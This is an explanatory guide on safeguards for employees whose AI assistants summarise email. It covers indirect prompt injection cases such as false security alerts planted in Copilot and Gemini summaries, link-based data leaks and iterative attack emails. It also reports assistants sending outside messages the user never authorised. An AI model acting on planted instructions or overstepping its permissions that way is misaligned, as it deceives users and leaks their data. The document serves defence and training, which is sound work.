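# Safeguards for employees who use AI assistants on email and documents

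## How AI assistants read email and documents, and what can go wrong

An AI assistant for office work, often called a copilot, reads, summarises and drafts email and documents for an employee. Microsoft 365 Copilot and Gemini in Google Workspace are built into their suppliers' own office software. ChatGPT and Claude can access a mailbox or file store through a connector, which lets an assistant from one supplier read or act in another service. All of them run on a large language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to continue the text it receives.

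Much of what these assistants read, including email, attachments, shared files and web pages, was written by people outside the organisation. Employees usually ask for a summary to avoid reading the originals, so they can easily miss mistakes in it. The summary may also include something that an outsider wanted them to believe. An assistant with enough access can send data outside the organisation or do something nobody asked for.

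### One request, step by step

Suppose an employee in a purchasing department types "summarise this week's mail from our supplier" into Copilot. According to Microsoft, the request then takes this path:

1. Copilot searches for related material through Microsoft Graph, the interface to the organisation's emails, chats and files. This is grounding: fetching emails and files related to a request so that the assistant can base its answer on them.
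2. Copilot adds the text it has found to the employee's request.
3. Copilot sends the enlarged request to the language model, which writes a response.
4. Copilot returns the response to the app, where the employee reads it.

Besides answering questions, some assistants have tool permissions, which let them take actions such as sending mail, searching files, opening links or running code. The model's output can trigger these actions.

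The search covers only what the employee has permission to open, which can be more than the employee remembers. Microsoft's *AI Application Security Series 1* gives the example of a person who changes department but keeps the old access rights, so Copilot can include the old department's data in its answers. Users can stop Copilot from drawing on work email and files by turning off Work IQ, a setting that is on by default for people with the Copilot add-on licence. For the supplier request, Copilot would then have nothing to summarise unless the employee attached the emails by hand.

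### Instructions and data in one stream of text

An attack is possible because the software adds the emails to the employee's request. Microsoft's July 2025 account of its defences explains that the software joins the outside text to the user's instruction and gives the model the combined text as input. The model has no dividing line between the employee's request and the supplier's emails, though a person given the same pages would see at once where one stops and the other begins.

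David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025). A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the tokens before it. It does this the same way whether a token came from the employee or a stranger.

SQL injection, an older problem with databases, looks similar. An attacker types a database command into a field on a web page, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the data so that the database never runs data as a command. Language models have no equivalent, because they don't distinguish internally between instructions and data.

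In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker places text in content the assistant reads, and the assistant treats it as an instruction from its user. The attack is indirect because the attacker needs no access to the assistant. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate can attack the model just by applying with a CV that contains an instruction to approve the application.

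Microsoft observes that software puts text into a model's input so that it will affect the output, so not every influence of this kind is a fault. The company calls it a vulnerability when the effect does harm, for example by leaking data or causing an action the user did not intend.

### Four failures

A summary can be wrong or incomplete even when no attacker is involved. A supplier might quote a price on Monday and correct it on Thursday, and the summary gives Monday's price. Or the supplier might mention at the end of a long email that a part is going out of production, and the summary leaves it out. Microsoft warns that Copilot can give outdated answers when users point it at an earlier version of a file, and tells them to review the sources and confirm critical details before they share or act on an answer. An employee who checks the sources carefully has a good chance of catching the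 wrong price, because the citation leads to the supplier's emails. The omission is harder to catch because the summary has no citation for information it leaves out. Only someone who reads the original email, or already knows what it should contain, will notice it.

An outsider can plant a message in an email so that the assistant passes it on to the employee. For example, the email might cause the assistant to add a line to its summary of the week's mail saying that a supplier's accounts department has a new telephone number. The line appears in the assistant's usual layout, next to accurate statements about deliveries. Whether the employee notices depends on how odd the line looks and whether they check it against another source. Google says that Gemini in Gmail warns users when it detects malicious content, and may then leave that content out or give no summary. If detection fails, the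 employee gets no warning and must rely on their own judgement.

Data can also leave the organisation. For example, when an employee asks for a summary of an email, the assistant might also look up rival suppliers' quotes and send them to a server the attacker controls. Microsoft describes several ways this can happen. One requires the employee to click a link, which gives an attentive person a chance to stop. Others need no click, and the employee has almost nothing to notice because the summary can look normal. EchoLeak, a flaw in Copilot that Microsoft has since fixed, could leak data without the victim's knowledge.

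The remaining failure is an unwanted action. The employee asks for a summary, and the assistant also replies to the supplier and confirms a revised order. This too can happen without an attacker, as *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) showed with a simulated email assistant that had permission to send mail. The assistant was given thousands of business emails and a user's request that covered reading only, such as a summary of pending legal mail, so it should not have sent any messages. Some of the emails falsely claimed that the assistant had authority to reply. The rest made ordinary requests, at times adding that an automated reply would be fine. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, sent a message in 54.0 per cent of cases with the false claim and in 49.8 per cent without it.

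Newer models do much better on such emails. On a sample of 150 scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent a message in under 1 per cent. Newer models still make mistakes when an email combines a permitted task with one that is not permitted. In 100 further scenarios, a colleague's email requested one task the assistant was allowed to do and one message to an outside contact that the user had not approved. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65 per cent of scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6 per cent. When the user's instructions also stated that external communication needed sign-off, the rate fell to zero for GPT-5.4 and Claude and to 12 per cent for GPT-5.2, which is still far too high for anything that binds the company.

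An employee can usually notice an unwanted action only afterwards, in the sent folder or when the supplier replies. The exception is when the assistant must show an approval prompt, which asks the user to confirm an action before it happens. Colleagues who receive the assistant's messages can't detect the problem any more easily. Microsoft points out that harmful links sent by an assistant from an employee's account pass the standard checks for forged senders, because the messages really do come from that account.

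### What suppliers' defences achieve

Suppliers have built defences that stop many attacks. Microsoft divides these defences into probabilistic ones, which make an attack less likely to work, and deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails whatever the model does.

Most defenses meant to stop an injection from working are probabilistic. Developers give the model standing instructions on how to treat outside text, and they mark that text so the model can better distinguish it from the user's request. A separate detector, Prompt Shields, scans for attacks before they can affect the answer. Microsoft assumes that some injections will still succeed, so it also limits the harm they can do. It has blocked some known ways that data could leak out through an answer. Administrators can restrict what Copilot uses with sensitivity labels (marks such as "Confidential" that software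 can act on) and data loss prevention (DLP) policies (rules that stop defined kinds of content from being processed or shared). Where a risk remains, Microsoft relies on the user's consent. For example, Copilot in Outlook can draft a message, but the employee has to approve the text and press send. Microsoft concedes that this makes the product less convenient.

The guarantees cover only particular routes and files. Nobody can yet detect injections deterministically, a problem Microsoft calls an open research challenge, so a new attack can still succeed through a route that nobody has closed.

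Google's position is much the same. Gavish (2026), of Google's security team for generative AI, writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection is not a technical problem "you 'solve' and move on". Gavish describes a cycle in which staff, automated systems and outside researchers look for new attacks, and Google reproduces each one, generates variants and retrains its defences on them. Google can also quickly change fixed rules, such as those on user confirmation and on which tools the assistant may use one after another. Gavish reports that training has lowered the success rate of attacks on Gemini but gives no figure, so customers cannot tell how much risk is left.

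Detectors can also miss false claims of authority. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested whether two of Meta's detectors, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, could tell emails containing such a claim from otherwise identical emails without one. They scored 0.43 and 0.59, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. The test was hard because the detectors were given only the email, not the user's request, and their training had prepared them for cruder attacks. But a fraudster writing to a purchasing department would use this kind of claim.

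### The position of the National Cyber Security Centre

David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection has been, and proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with extensive rights that somebody with fewer rights tricks into using them. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but a language model stays confusable, so David C advises organisations to reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack, and not to use a language model where they cannot tolerate the remaining risk. He also warns buyers to beware of any product whose seller claims it can "stop" prompt injection.

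The most useful part of the advice is a rule that David C takes from an online discussion between the developer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. While a model processes text from some party, it should have no more rights than that party. The supplier cannot search the purchasing department's files or send mail from the employee's account, so the assistant should not be able to do either while it is working on the supplier's email. It could still write the summary, but much of what makes an assistant attractive, such as finding the contract and drafting and sending the reply in one go, would have to wait or happen separately.

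In May 2026 the NCSC added to this advice, without softening it, by joining agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada and New Zealand in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). Agentic AI systems plan and act with little human intervention, so the guidance applies more to assistants with tool permissions than to those that only summarise. The agencies want organisations to use such systems only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and they cite an email assistant with write access to any inbox as an example of permissions that are too broad. Taken literally, this would exclude many office deployments, because an ordinary mailbox contains prices, contracts and personal details. The NCSC's own summary of the guidance, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, adds that before deployment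 organisations should decide who owns the system, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it.

The NCSC issued interim advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems did things nobody had authorised. Its central point, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), is that organisations should not rely solely on the safeguards built into a model, because attackers may bypass them or they may be too weak for higher-stakes uses. The advice is mainly for organisations that give AI systems a lot of autonomy. According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, it distinguishes between systems that need a person to approve each action beforehand, systems that people watch and can intervene in, and systems that run with no human review. For higher-risk uses,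 it recommends human oversight together with technical limits, and named people responsible for what the system does. Formal guidance is still in preparation.

### Why better models may not be enough

David C's argument depends on how language models work. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's argument would hold even for a model that separated instructions from data perfectly. Suppose someone emails to request a travel refund and says that the head of department has approved it. This claim may be true. An assistant that ignores all such claims will fail to process approved refunds, while one that accepts them will pay anyone who claims to have approval.

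The proof compares two situations. In one, the approval is real and the assistant should act. In the other, an attacker has produced an email that looks the same and contradicts nothing the assistant can check. Since the assistant has identical information in both, it must act with the same probability, *p*, in both. It then carries out the attack with probability *p* and blocks the legitimate request with probability 1 − *p*. These error rates always add up to one, so no training can lower both.

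The proof does not establish how often this situation arises, which depends on what the assistant can verify. Checking the claim against a record or asking the user would resolve the ambiguity. According to the paper, defences are not futile, but the ambiguity is likely to become more common as assistants act more independently. A human clerk with only the email to go on would be stuck in the same way, but a clerk can telephone the head of department.

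They also tested how far an attacker could get by revising the email after each failure. The target was Claude Sonnet 4.6, again with a user who had not authorised any sending. A second copy of the model played the attacker and wrote emails that falsely presented the user as having agreed, with up to 15 attempts in each of three independent series. The share of scenarios in which the assistant sent a message rose from 0.67 per cent to 96.7 per cent. The attacking copy had the assistant's standing instructions and feedback on every attempt, which an outsider would not normally have. But an outsider might not need them, because the best of these emails also worked unchanged on GPT-5.4 in 63.3 per cent of cases and on Gemini 3 Pro in 92.6 per cent.

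### A test in which no attack succeeded

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). In the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, an automated check reviews each action in place of the user and blocks those it classes as dangerous. Other software scans incoming content for planted instructions. Anthropic commissioned a company called Trajectory Labs to attack the tool. The company ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. An attempt counted as successful if it led to an irreversible and harmful action, such as leaking sensitive data or committing financial fraud.

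Most of the protection came from the models rather than the added check. With the check switched off, the attacks' average success rate across Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09 per cent. The same attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 5.83 per cent of attempts with OpenAI's automatic review and 19.03 per cent without it, so they can work against a current model.

The test provides only limited evidence about office use, though. Trajectory Labs tested a programming tool connected to a test browser, not an assistant in a company mailbox. It had tuned the attacks on an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to the models under test. No successes in 720 independent attempts would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4 per cent. But the attempts were ten runs of each of 72 scenarios, and runs of the same scenario are not independent. Counting each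 scenario once raises the limit to about 4 per cent.

Results also depend on the setting. VentureBeat reports that the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, at least one of 200 attempts succeeded in 57.1 per cent of cases, even with safeguards on. Within three weeks of Anthropic's announcement, Willison (2026) drew attention to an attack on auto mode by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who puts its success rate at 80 per cent.

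The 720 attempts and the 96.7 per cent figure are therefore compatible. In the Trajectory Labs test, Anthropic's models resisted attacks prepared on an older Anthropic model, and Anthropic describes the later Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to that date on an external benchmark of indirect prompt injection. That resistance may not hold against an attacker who can rehearse on the product in use, and the emails rehearsed on Claude Sonnet 4.6 often worked on other suppliers' models too. On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. This extends the check to office work, but the published data still cover only Claude Code.

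An organisation therefore has to add safeguards of its own. Some depend on an employee's attention, while others work without it:

| Safeguard | Who carries it out | Failure it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the original email before acting on a summary | Employee | Honest error, planted message |
| Training in what to look for | Manager arranges it, employee applies it | Planted message |
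| Limits on tools and connectors | Administrator | Data sent outside, unwanted action |
| Limits on what the assistant may read | Administrator | Data sent outside, planted message |
| Approval prompts | Administrator sets them where the product allows, employee answers them | Unwanted action |
| Confirmation through a separate channel, such as a phone number already on file | Manager sets the rule, employee makes the call | Planted message that leads to a payment or a change of bank details |
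| Review of documents before use | Manager sets the policy, a named employee checks | Honest error or omission |

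## False security alerts inside email summaries: Copilot in 2026 and Gemini in 2025

Opening the original email before acting on a summary is the easiest of these safeguards to adopt, because it requires no new software or permission. Two demonstrations show why this safeguard matters and where it falls short. In both, an ordinary-looking email led an assistant to add a false security warning to its summary.

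### The Copilot tests

*CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH* (March 2026), from the security company Permiso, describes the more recent demonstration. Permiso researcher Andi Ahmeti found the flaw. The test email looked like routine business mail but contained an indirect prompt injection. Copilot's summary began with a normal account of the business content, followed by a notice headed "Action Required" that warned of a sign-in from an unrecognised device and told the reader to secure the account. A link underneath, supposedly for doing this, led to an address the attacker had chosen.

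This is phishing, in which a fraudster poses as someone trustworthy to obtain passwords, money or data. The fraudster usually has to make the email look official, but here Copilot's summary made the false alert look official.

In one test, the email also made Copilot search the user's recent Teams messages and put what it found into the link. A user who clicked the link to protect their account could have sent those messages to the attacker. Permiso confirmed that Copilot placed internal text in the link, but it describes the theft as realistic, not certain. The outcome would depend on what Copilot could retrieve, how the app displayed links and which other controls the organisation had.

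Permiso tried three ways of summarising an email with Copilot, and they behaved quite differently:

| Place | What Copilot did |
|---|---|
| Outlook's Summarize button, which puts a summary at the top of the message | Refused to summarise the most obvious test email. With longer, more realistic emails, it sometimes gave a normal summary and sometimes let parts of the attacker's text through |
| The Copilot chat pane at the side of Outlook | Usually ignored the attacker's instruction or refused to follow it, but obeyed in some instances, depending on the email program |
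| Copilot in Teams | Was the most likely to give a normal-looking summary with the attacker's text at the end |

Permiso doesn't report how many times it ran each test, so the table ranks the versions of Copilot but doesn't give their failure rates. The ranking still matters because most employees think of Copilot as one product, and Permiso expects them to gradually move to whichever version gives them an answer. Someone who gets a refusal from the Summarize button might try again in Teams, where the attack was more likely to work. Employees would do better to treat a refusal as a reason to stop and report the email.

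### The fix, and what customers had to do

Permiso reported the problem to Microsoft on 23 January 2026. Microsoft reproduced it on 28 January and over the next two days found that the way certain apps displayed content and handled links had contributed to it. By 17 February Microsoft had begun to release fixes in stages, and on 11 March it confirmed that they had reached all the affected products. The next day Microsoft published the flaw in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2026-26133, and Permiso published its findings.

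The fix came almost seven weeks after the first report. Customers had no public warning during that time, so an employee who saw a false alert could rely only on Copilot's existing filters and their own judgement.

The fix also required customers to update their apps. Microsoft's advisory, reproduced in GCVE's *MSRC_CVE-2026-26133* (2026), lists 20 apps that need a newer version. Nineteen run on phones and tablets, including Outlook and Teams for iPhone and Android, and the other is Outlook for Mac. An employee with an old version of Outlook on a phone could therefore have remained exposed after Microsoft had finished its part. Administrators can handle this better than staff because they can require updates on every device that opens company mail.

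Microsoft rated the flaw 7.1 out of 10 for severity. Its advisory records no exploitation and calls future exploitation "less likely", which partly reflects the situation when Microsoft published it. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also entered "none" under exploitation on 16 March, according to the CVE record at GCVE (2026). The Permiso case is therefore a demonstration that Copilot could produce the false notice, with no measured victims. Nobody counted how many employees would have believed the notice.

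### The earlier Gemini case

A similar attack had worked on Gemini eight months before Permiso published. Figueroa (2025) described it in *Phishing For Gemini* on 10 July 2025 for 0DIN, a Mozilla programme that collects reports of flaws in AI products. An outside researcher had submitted the finding. When the recipient asked Gemini to summarise an email, Gemini added a warning that the recipient's Gmail password had been compromised and gave a telephone number to call. The email needed no link or attachment because the fraud would take place on the phone.

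Google told Fox News that it was deploying updated safeguards and had not seen anyone use this technique in a real attack. It had described its main defences four weeks before Figueroa's post, in *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025).

One of these defences replaces unsafe links in a summary with the words "suspicious link removed". It could not have stopped the fake password warning, which contained a phone number but no link. The filters that leave out malicious content might have blocked it, but Google was still introducing them in June.

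The same gap could matter for Copilot. According to Permiso, the causes Microsoft identified concerned display and links, but a false notice with only a phone number needs no special layout or link. Figueroa suggests that security teams scan finished summaries for phone numbers, web addresses and urgent security language. This would catch the parts of a summary that an employee might act on, but it would also flag many genuine ones.

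### Do people trust a summary more than the email?

Permiso argues that the attack is dangerous because readers trust the assistant, and so trust whatever the sender has caused it to write. *AI Email Summaries Create a New Phishing Attack Surface* (Underhill, 2026) quotes Ahmeti's view that people have learned to distrust suspicious emails but "that skepticism does not transfer to AI-generated summaries". *Important Security Alert*, ASLM's notice to its staff about the Gemini attack, makes the same assumption.

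The claim is plausible, but Permiso tested software, not people. No experiment appears to compare employees' trust in a work email with their trust in a summary of it. The nearest evidence comes from other settings and supports only part of the claim.

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, asked 278 people to judge four products from Amazon, including a camera and a dog lead. Each person read the product description, then an AI summary of customer reviews and four of the reviews themselves, in either order, and rated the product after each step. The researchers varied whether the summaries and reviews were positive or negative, so the two sometimes disagreed.

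The summaries changed people's ratings, but overall no more than the reviews did. When the two disagreed, people's ratings moved further towards the reviews. If people generally trusted a summary more than its source, their ratings should have moved further towards the summaries.

But a summary had much more effect when people read it first, while the reviews had about the same effect in either position. People also underestimated the summaries. In about 28 per cent of cases, they ranked the reviews as more helpful even though the summary had moved their rating more.

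Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect of placement in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, which tested 2,004 people with mock search pages about disputed health topics. Summaries moved people's attitudes towards the view they presented, and the effect was stronger when the summary was at the top of the page than in the middle. Placement made no clear difference to what people intended to do, which is closer than attitudes are to the decision whether to click.

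Employees usually read an email's summary before the email itself, and often read nothing else. The findings on order are therefore relevant to the office, but they don't guarantee that the original will correct a false impression. In the shopping experiment, negative reviews openly contradicted a positive summary. A supplier's email about deliveries merely omits the sign-in warning that appears in its summary, and the employee has to see why that omission matters.

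Trust also varies from person to person. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) tested an AI tool for reviewing research literature. In that test, 22 of 63 participants reported high trust in summaries they had not checked, although the average answer was neutral. A fraudster can send the same email to thousands of people, so the fraud can succeed even if only a minority trust the summary.

One experiment did use a mailbox, but it tested a different kind of attack. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks with AI assistants that the researchers had compromised. In the mail task, the assistant sent out private information and deleted the evidence. Only 9.3 per cent of participants who saw a general warning at the start noticed anything odd, compared with 15 per cent of those whose work was interrupted by an alert. Participants did not have to judge a false notice,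 so the result is limited evidence about trust in summaries. It does suggest that employees told only to stay alert will miss a good deal. Across the tasks, participants who had said they often checked AI output did no better than the rest.

### Four reading habits

Staff therefore need habits that specify what to do and when. Four such habits follow from the two cases. The next case, a trial of phishing training at UC San Diego Health, provides evidence on whether people can learn habits like these.

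**Employees should open the original email before acting on a summary.** In the Gemini case, and in one version of the Copilot attack that Permiso describes, the original looks like normal mail and the warning appears only in the summary, so an employee who compares the two can spot the fraud. Checking the original also reveals the assistant's own mistakes and omissions.

Asking the assistant whether its own warning is genuine is a poor substitute for checking the original email. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared people who checked AI answers against the original document with others who used AI-written supporting information. The second group trusted the AI more and accepted more of its answers, although 30 per cent of the answers were wrong.

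Checking the original email will not expose a fraud that the summary reports accurately, such as a sender's false claim that the bank details have changed. Payments therefore need a confirming call to a number already on file. Checking also comes too late if the assistant leaked data while producing the summary.

**Employees should treat any alert, link, phone number or deadline in a summary as the sender's words**, because they cannot see which parts of the summary came from a stranger. The National Cyber Security Centre advises that an assistant should have no more rights than the author of the text it is processing. Similarly, employees should trust a summary no more than the email behind it. For example, a supplier can reasonably set a deadline for an order, but it cannot know about a sign-in to the employee's Microsoft account. If the summary covers several emails, the employee should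 assume that the least familiar sender wrote the alert until they have found its source.

This habit alone would have stopped both demonstrated attacks, because the Gemini fraud required the user to make a phone call and the Copilot fraud required the user to click a link, even in the test that put Teams messages into the link.

This safeguard can also lead an employee to distrust a genuine warning. Gemini shows a security banner when it has blocked malicious content, and a busy employee may mistake the banner for part of the summary. The mistake does little harm if they leave the link alone and check the account another way. A more serious weakness is that a false price or delivery date doesn't look like an alert, so nothing prompts the employee to doubt it.

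**Employees can check a security alert by opening the account page from their own bookmark.** If somebody has really signed in from an unknown device, the account's security page should show it. Using a bookmark avoids the attacker's link, so it protects even an employee who completely believes the false notice, which the other habits don't. For a phone call, the equivalent is using the number in the company directory. IT departments can make this easier by putting the right bookmark on every work computer. Some claims, such as a supplier's new bank details, can't be checked against an account page.

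**Employees should report odd summaries** to the company's security team promptly, because colleagues may have received the same email and the team can warn them and remove it. The report should include a picture of the summary and the original email, which the team needs to find the cause. Gmail users can also report a deceptive message as phishing, and can separately send Google feedback on an unsafe or inaccurate Gemini response. An employee who sends only the Gemini feedback may leave the security team unaware of the attack, so managers should name one internal address for reporting both deceptive emails and odd summaries.

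Most people won't report, however. Jacobs, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) sent a simulated phishing email to more than 50,000 Walmart employees, of whom 16.81 per cent reported it and 7.22 per cent clicked. At that rate, a mass mailing to a large company would produce thousands of reports, more than enough for a warning, but an email sent to one person in accounts would probably produce none. The reporting rate for false notices in summaries could be lower still, because staff have had less practice with them.

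### From summary to decision

Suppose the purchasing employee from the earlier example asks Copilot in Teams to summarise a supplier's email. The summary states that 400 brackets will arrive on 16 March instead of 9 March and that the supplier needs an answer by Friday. Underneath is a notice about an unrecognised sign-in, with a link to verify the employee's identity. The employee could deal with it like this:

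1. The summary contains two requests, to answer the supplier and to verify an identity. The employee opens the original before doing either.
2. The original contains the new delivery date and Friday's deadline, but no visible mention of a sign-in. The employee leaves the link alone.
3. The employee opens the account's security page from a bookmark. It lists only familiar devices. Had it listed a strange one, the next step would be a call to the IT department.
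4. The employee sends the email and a picture of the summary to the security team.
5. The employee does not answer the supplier yet. An email that produced a false alert may come from an impostor or from a supplier whose own mailbox an attacker controls. A call to the supplier's usual number settles whether the delivery has really moved.

The delivery request came from the same email as the alert, but it looks harmless once the employee has dealt with the alert, so the last step is easy to forget. The decision would be the same if the original email had also shown the sign-in warning, because a bracket supplier is no more credible about sign-ins in an email than in a summary.

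### Keeping the time saved

One objection is that employees use summaries to avoid opening every email. *Need or Reputation?* (2026) cites a six-month field experiment across 66 firms in which workers with a generative AI tool saved about two hours a week on email. Suppose an employee receives 40 emails a day and takes 45 seconds to open and read each one. Reading them all would take two and a half hours over a five-day week, more than the tool saves.

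If only six of the 40 emails contain a request, opening those takes about 23 minutes a week and leaves more than an hour and a half of the time saved. The numbers of emails and seconds are illustrative, and the two hours probably include time saved on drafting as well as reading, but the time the habit takes depends on how many emails it covers. The habit should therefore apply when a summary includes a request to click, call, pay, send information, approve something or meet a deadline. An employee who only wants to know whether Thursday's meeting has moved can rely on the summary and accept a small risk of error.

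A fixed trigger also suits the way people work. *Phishing emails and multitasking don’t mix, new study shows* (Binghamton University, 2026) describes a study that found people become significantly worse at detecting phishing when they multitask. Leaving the decision to instinct is also risky. In *VizCopilot* (2025), a study of a workplace chatbot, people were less likely to check an answer when their question felt simple, and they often misjudged how simple it was. Asking for an email summary feels very simple, so employees may not check the result.

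The trigger should also cover new contact or payment details, even when the summary doesn't ask for anything. For example, a summary might mention that a supplier's accounts department has a new telephone number. The employee saves the false number and uses it a month later to check an invoice. By then it looks like a number already on file, so the call that should expose the fraud goes to the fraudster. Before saving new details, employees should open the original email and confirm the change through the old details.

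## Can staff be trained to notice? Phishing training at UC San Diego Health

The reading habits help only employees who remember them on a busy day, perhaps months after a course. No trial appears to have tested training employees to spot false notices in AI summaries, so the evidence has to come from trials of phishing training. One of the largest took place at UC San Diego Health.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed results for 19,789 employees, including doctors, nurses and office staff. In each of eight months between January and October 2023, UC San Diego Health sent them a simulated phishing email. The ten different emails covered subjects such as an account problem, a shared document or a parking fine. Anyone who clicked the link failed that month's test and immediately saw a web page. This is embedded training,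 which delivers the lesson straight after the mistake.

The organisation had randomly divided the employees into five groups of about 3,950, and each group saw a different page:

- an error message that did not mention phishing (the control group)
- general tips on avoiding phishing
- an interactive exercise, with questions about an example email
- tips that pointed out the warning signs in the email the person had just fallen for
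- an interactive exercise about that same email

### About 17 fewer clicks per thousand emails

Training lowered the click rate by only 1.7 percentage points compared with the control group. The same result can be stated as a 9.5 per cent relative reduction, which sounds far more impressive.

Averaged across the ten emails, 13.76 per cent of the control group clicked, compared with 12.04 per cent of the trained groups. That is an absolute reduction of 1.72 percentage points, or 12.5 per cent of the control group's rate. Ho and colleagues' 9.5 per cent is a reduction in the odds of clicking, and comes from a statistical model that also accounts for which email people received, in which month, and how often they had clicked before.

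A manager deciding whether to pay for training needs the absolute figure. If 1,000 employees each receive one of these emails, training prevents about 17 clicks, and about 120 employees still click.

| Subject of the email | Control group | Trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Login problem | 3.44% | 0.97–1.27% |
| Outlook password | 1.62% | 1.52–2.41% |
| Docusign document | 11.06% | 9.75–10.20% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.39% | 16.37–20.07% |
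| Holiday policy | 31.02% | 29.85–31.99% |

Training cut the click rate for the login email by about two-thirds, but that was a drop of little more than two percentage points because few people clicked even without training. For the email about holiday policy, nearly a third of people clicked, with or without training. The choice of email mattered much more than the training. The title of UC San Diego's announcement, *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams*, slightly overstates the result, because training did prevent some clicks.

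The false notices in the Copilot and Gemini summaries were account alerts. In the UC San Diego Health trial, the two phishing emails about accounts fooled the fewest people, under 2 per cent each. Employees may have learned to distrust such alerts in email, but the trial can't show whether they would distrust one in a summary, where they may not see the sender's address next to it.

### Why the training achieved so little

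Most employees spent little time on the training page. Depending on the type of training, they closed it immediately in 37 to 51 per cent of sessions, although software that blocks scripts may account for some of these. More than half of all sessions ended within ten seconds, and over three-quarters within a minute. Employees completed only 24 per cent of sessions. The rate was nearly the same for first sessions (23 per cent) and later ones (24 per cent), so fatigue alone does not explain it.

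Embedded training also misses most of the staff. In a typical month about 10 per cent of employees clicked, so the other 90 per cent received no lesson that month. Over the eight months, 56 per cent of employees clicked at least once, so many of those who missed the lesson in a given month needed it.

The organisation also required everyone to take an annual security course with videos and quizzes. Employees who had finished it in the past month clicked on phishing links about as often as those who had not taken it for over a year. Because the course was compulsory, Ho and colleagues had no untrained group for comparison, so they could not rule out a benefit that never faded. Such a lasting benefit seems unlikely, because earlier studies they cite found that gains on security quizzes disappeared within months.

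The trial covered one organisation and counted only clicks, which overstate the damage. In a benchmark by the security company Fortra, 5.42 per cent of recipients clicked but only 1.99 per cent entered a password, according to Campus Technology's *Phishing Report Emphasizes Importance of Building a Security Culture* (2026).

Other research gives little reason to think UC San Diego Health was unusual. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun followed more than 14,000 employees of another organisation for 15 months and found that embedded training did not help and could have harmful side effects. In a smaller follow-up, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), training helped a little, but no more than emails that warned of consequences for failing future tests. The training also made some employees overconfident.

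### Emails without the usual signs

Phishing courses often teach people to look for signs such as a generic greeting or an urgent tone. AI can remove these signs by writing a different email for each person. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, tested this on 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university. Some received a generic phishing email, and others received one that a language model had written using public information about them, for about three US cents each. About 10 per cent clicked on the personalised emails and about 4 per cent on the generic ones.

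The researchers describe this as almost tripling the click rate, but they were partly comparing different people. Only employees with public information online could receive a personalised email, while most of the generic emails went to employees without any. Among those with public information, 330 of the 3,177 personalised emails delivered led to a click (10.4 per cent), compared with 32 of 547 generic ones (5.9 per cent), so personalisation nearly doubled the click rate in this group.

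The effect could well be larger elsewhere, because the university had sent staff training material and told them to expect simulated phishing, and the researchers used fairly small models that ran on their own hardware. A human researcher who spent seven minutes on each email persuaded 24 of 99 people to click, so better models could persuade more people than these did.

The experiment had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the university's training helped. It does show that a tenth of employees will click on a convincing email even after a warning. Nobody in the experiment used an AI summary, but summaries could also make the usual signs of phishing harder to see, because the assistant rewrites the email in its own style.

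It is also unclear which cues a course should teach employees to look for. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) compared 26 cues of five types in its phishing test at Walmart, described in Jacobs, Dawkins and colleagues' *Phish Out of Water* (2026). Preliminary survey results suggest that the type of cue did not affect whether employees clicked.

### Can an AI tool do the noticing?

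If people miss so much, an employer might have an AI tool check their email. In *The Impact of LLM Assistance on User Spam Detection*, Morales Flores, Jhaveri and colleagues (2025) asked 295 people to judge four emails in an imitation of Gmail. Those who worked alone were right 72.5 per cent of the time, and those with a chatbot 70.8 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, which is now very old, and the researchers chose two emails because it had already misjudged them. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well a current model would detect phishing.

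Almost everyone with access to the chatbot asked it to classify the emails. When explaining their verdict on a fake Netflix email, 89.7 per cent of people working alone mentioned the sender and 76.1 per cent mentioned the link, compared with 45.0 and 32.1 per cent of those with the chatbot. People with the chatbot were about twice as likely to report learning something, though they judged the emails no better.

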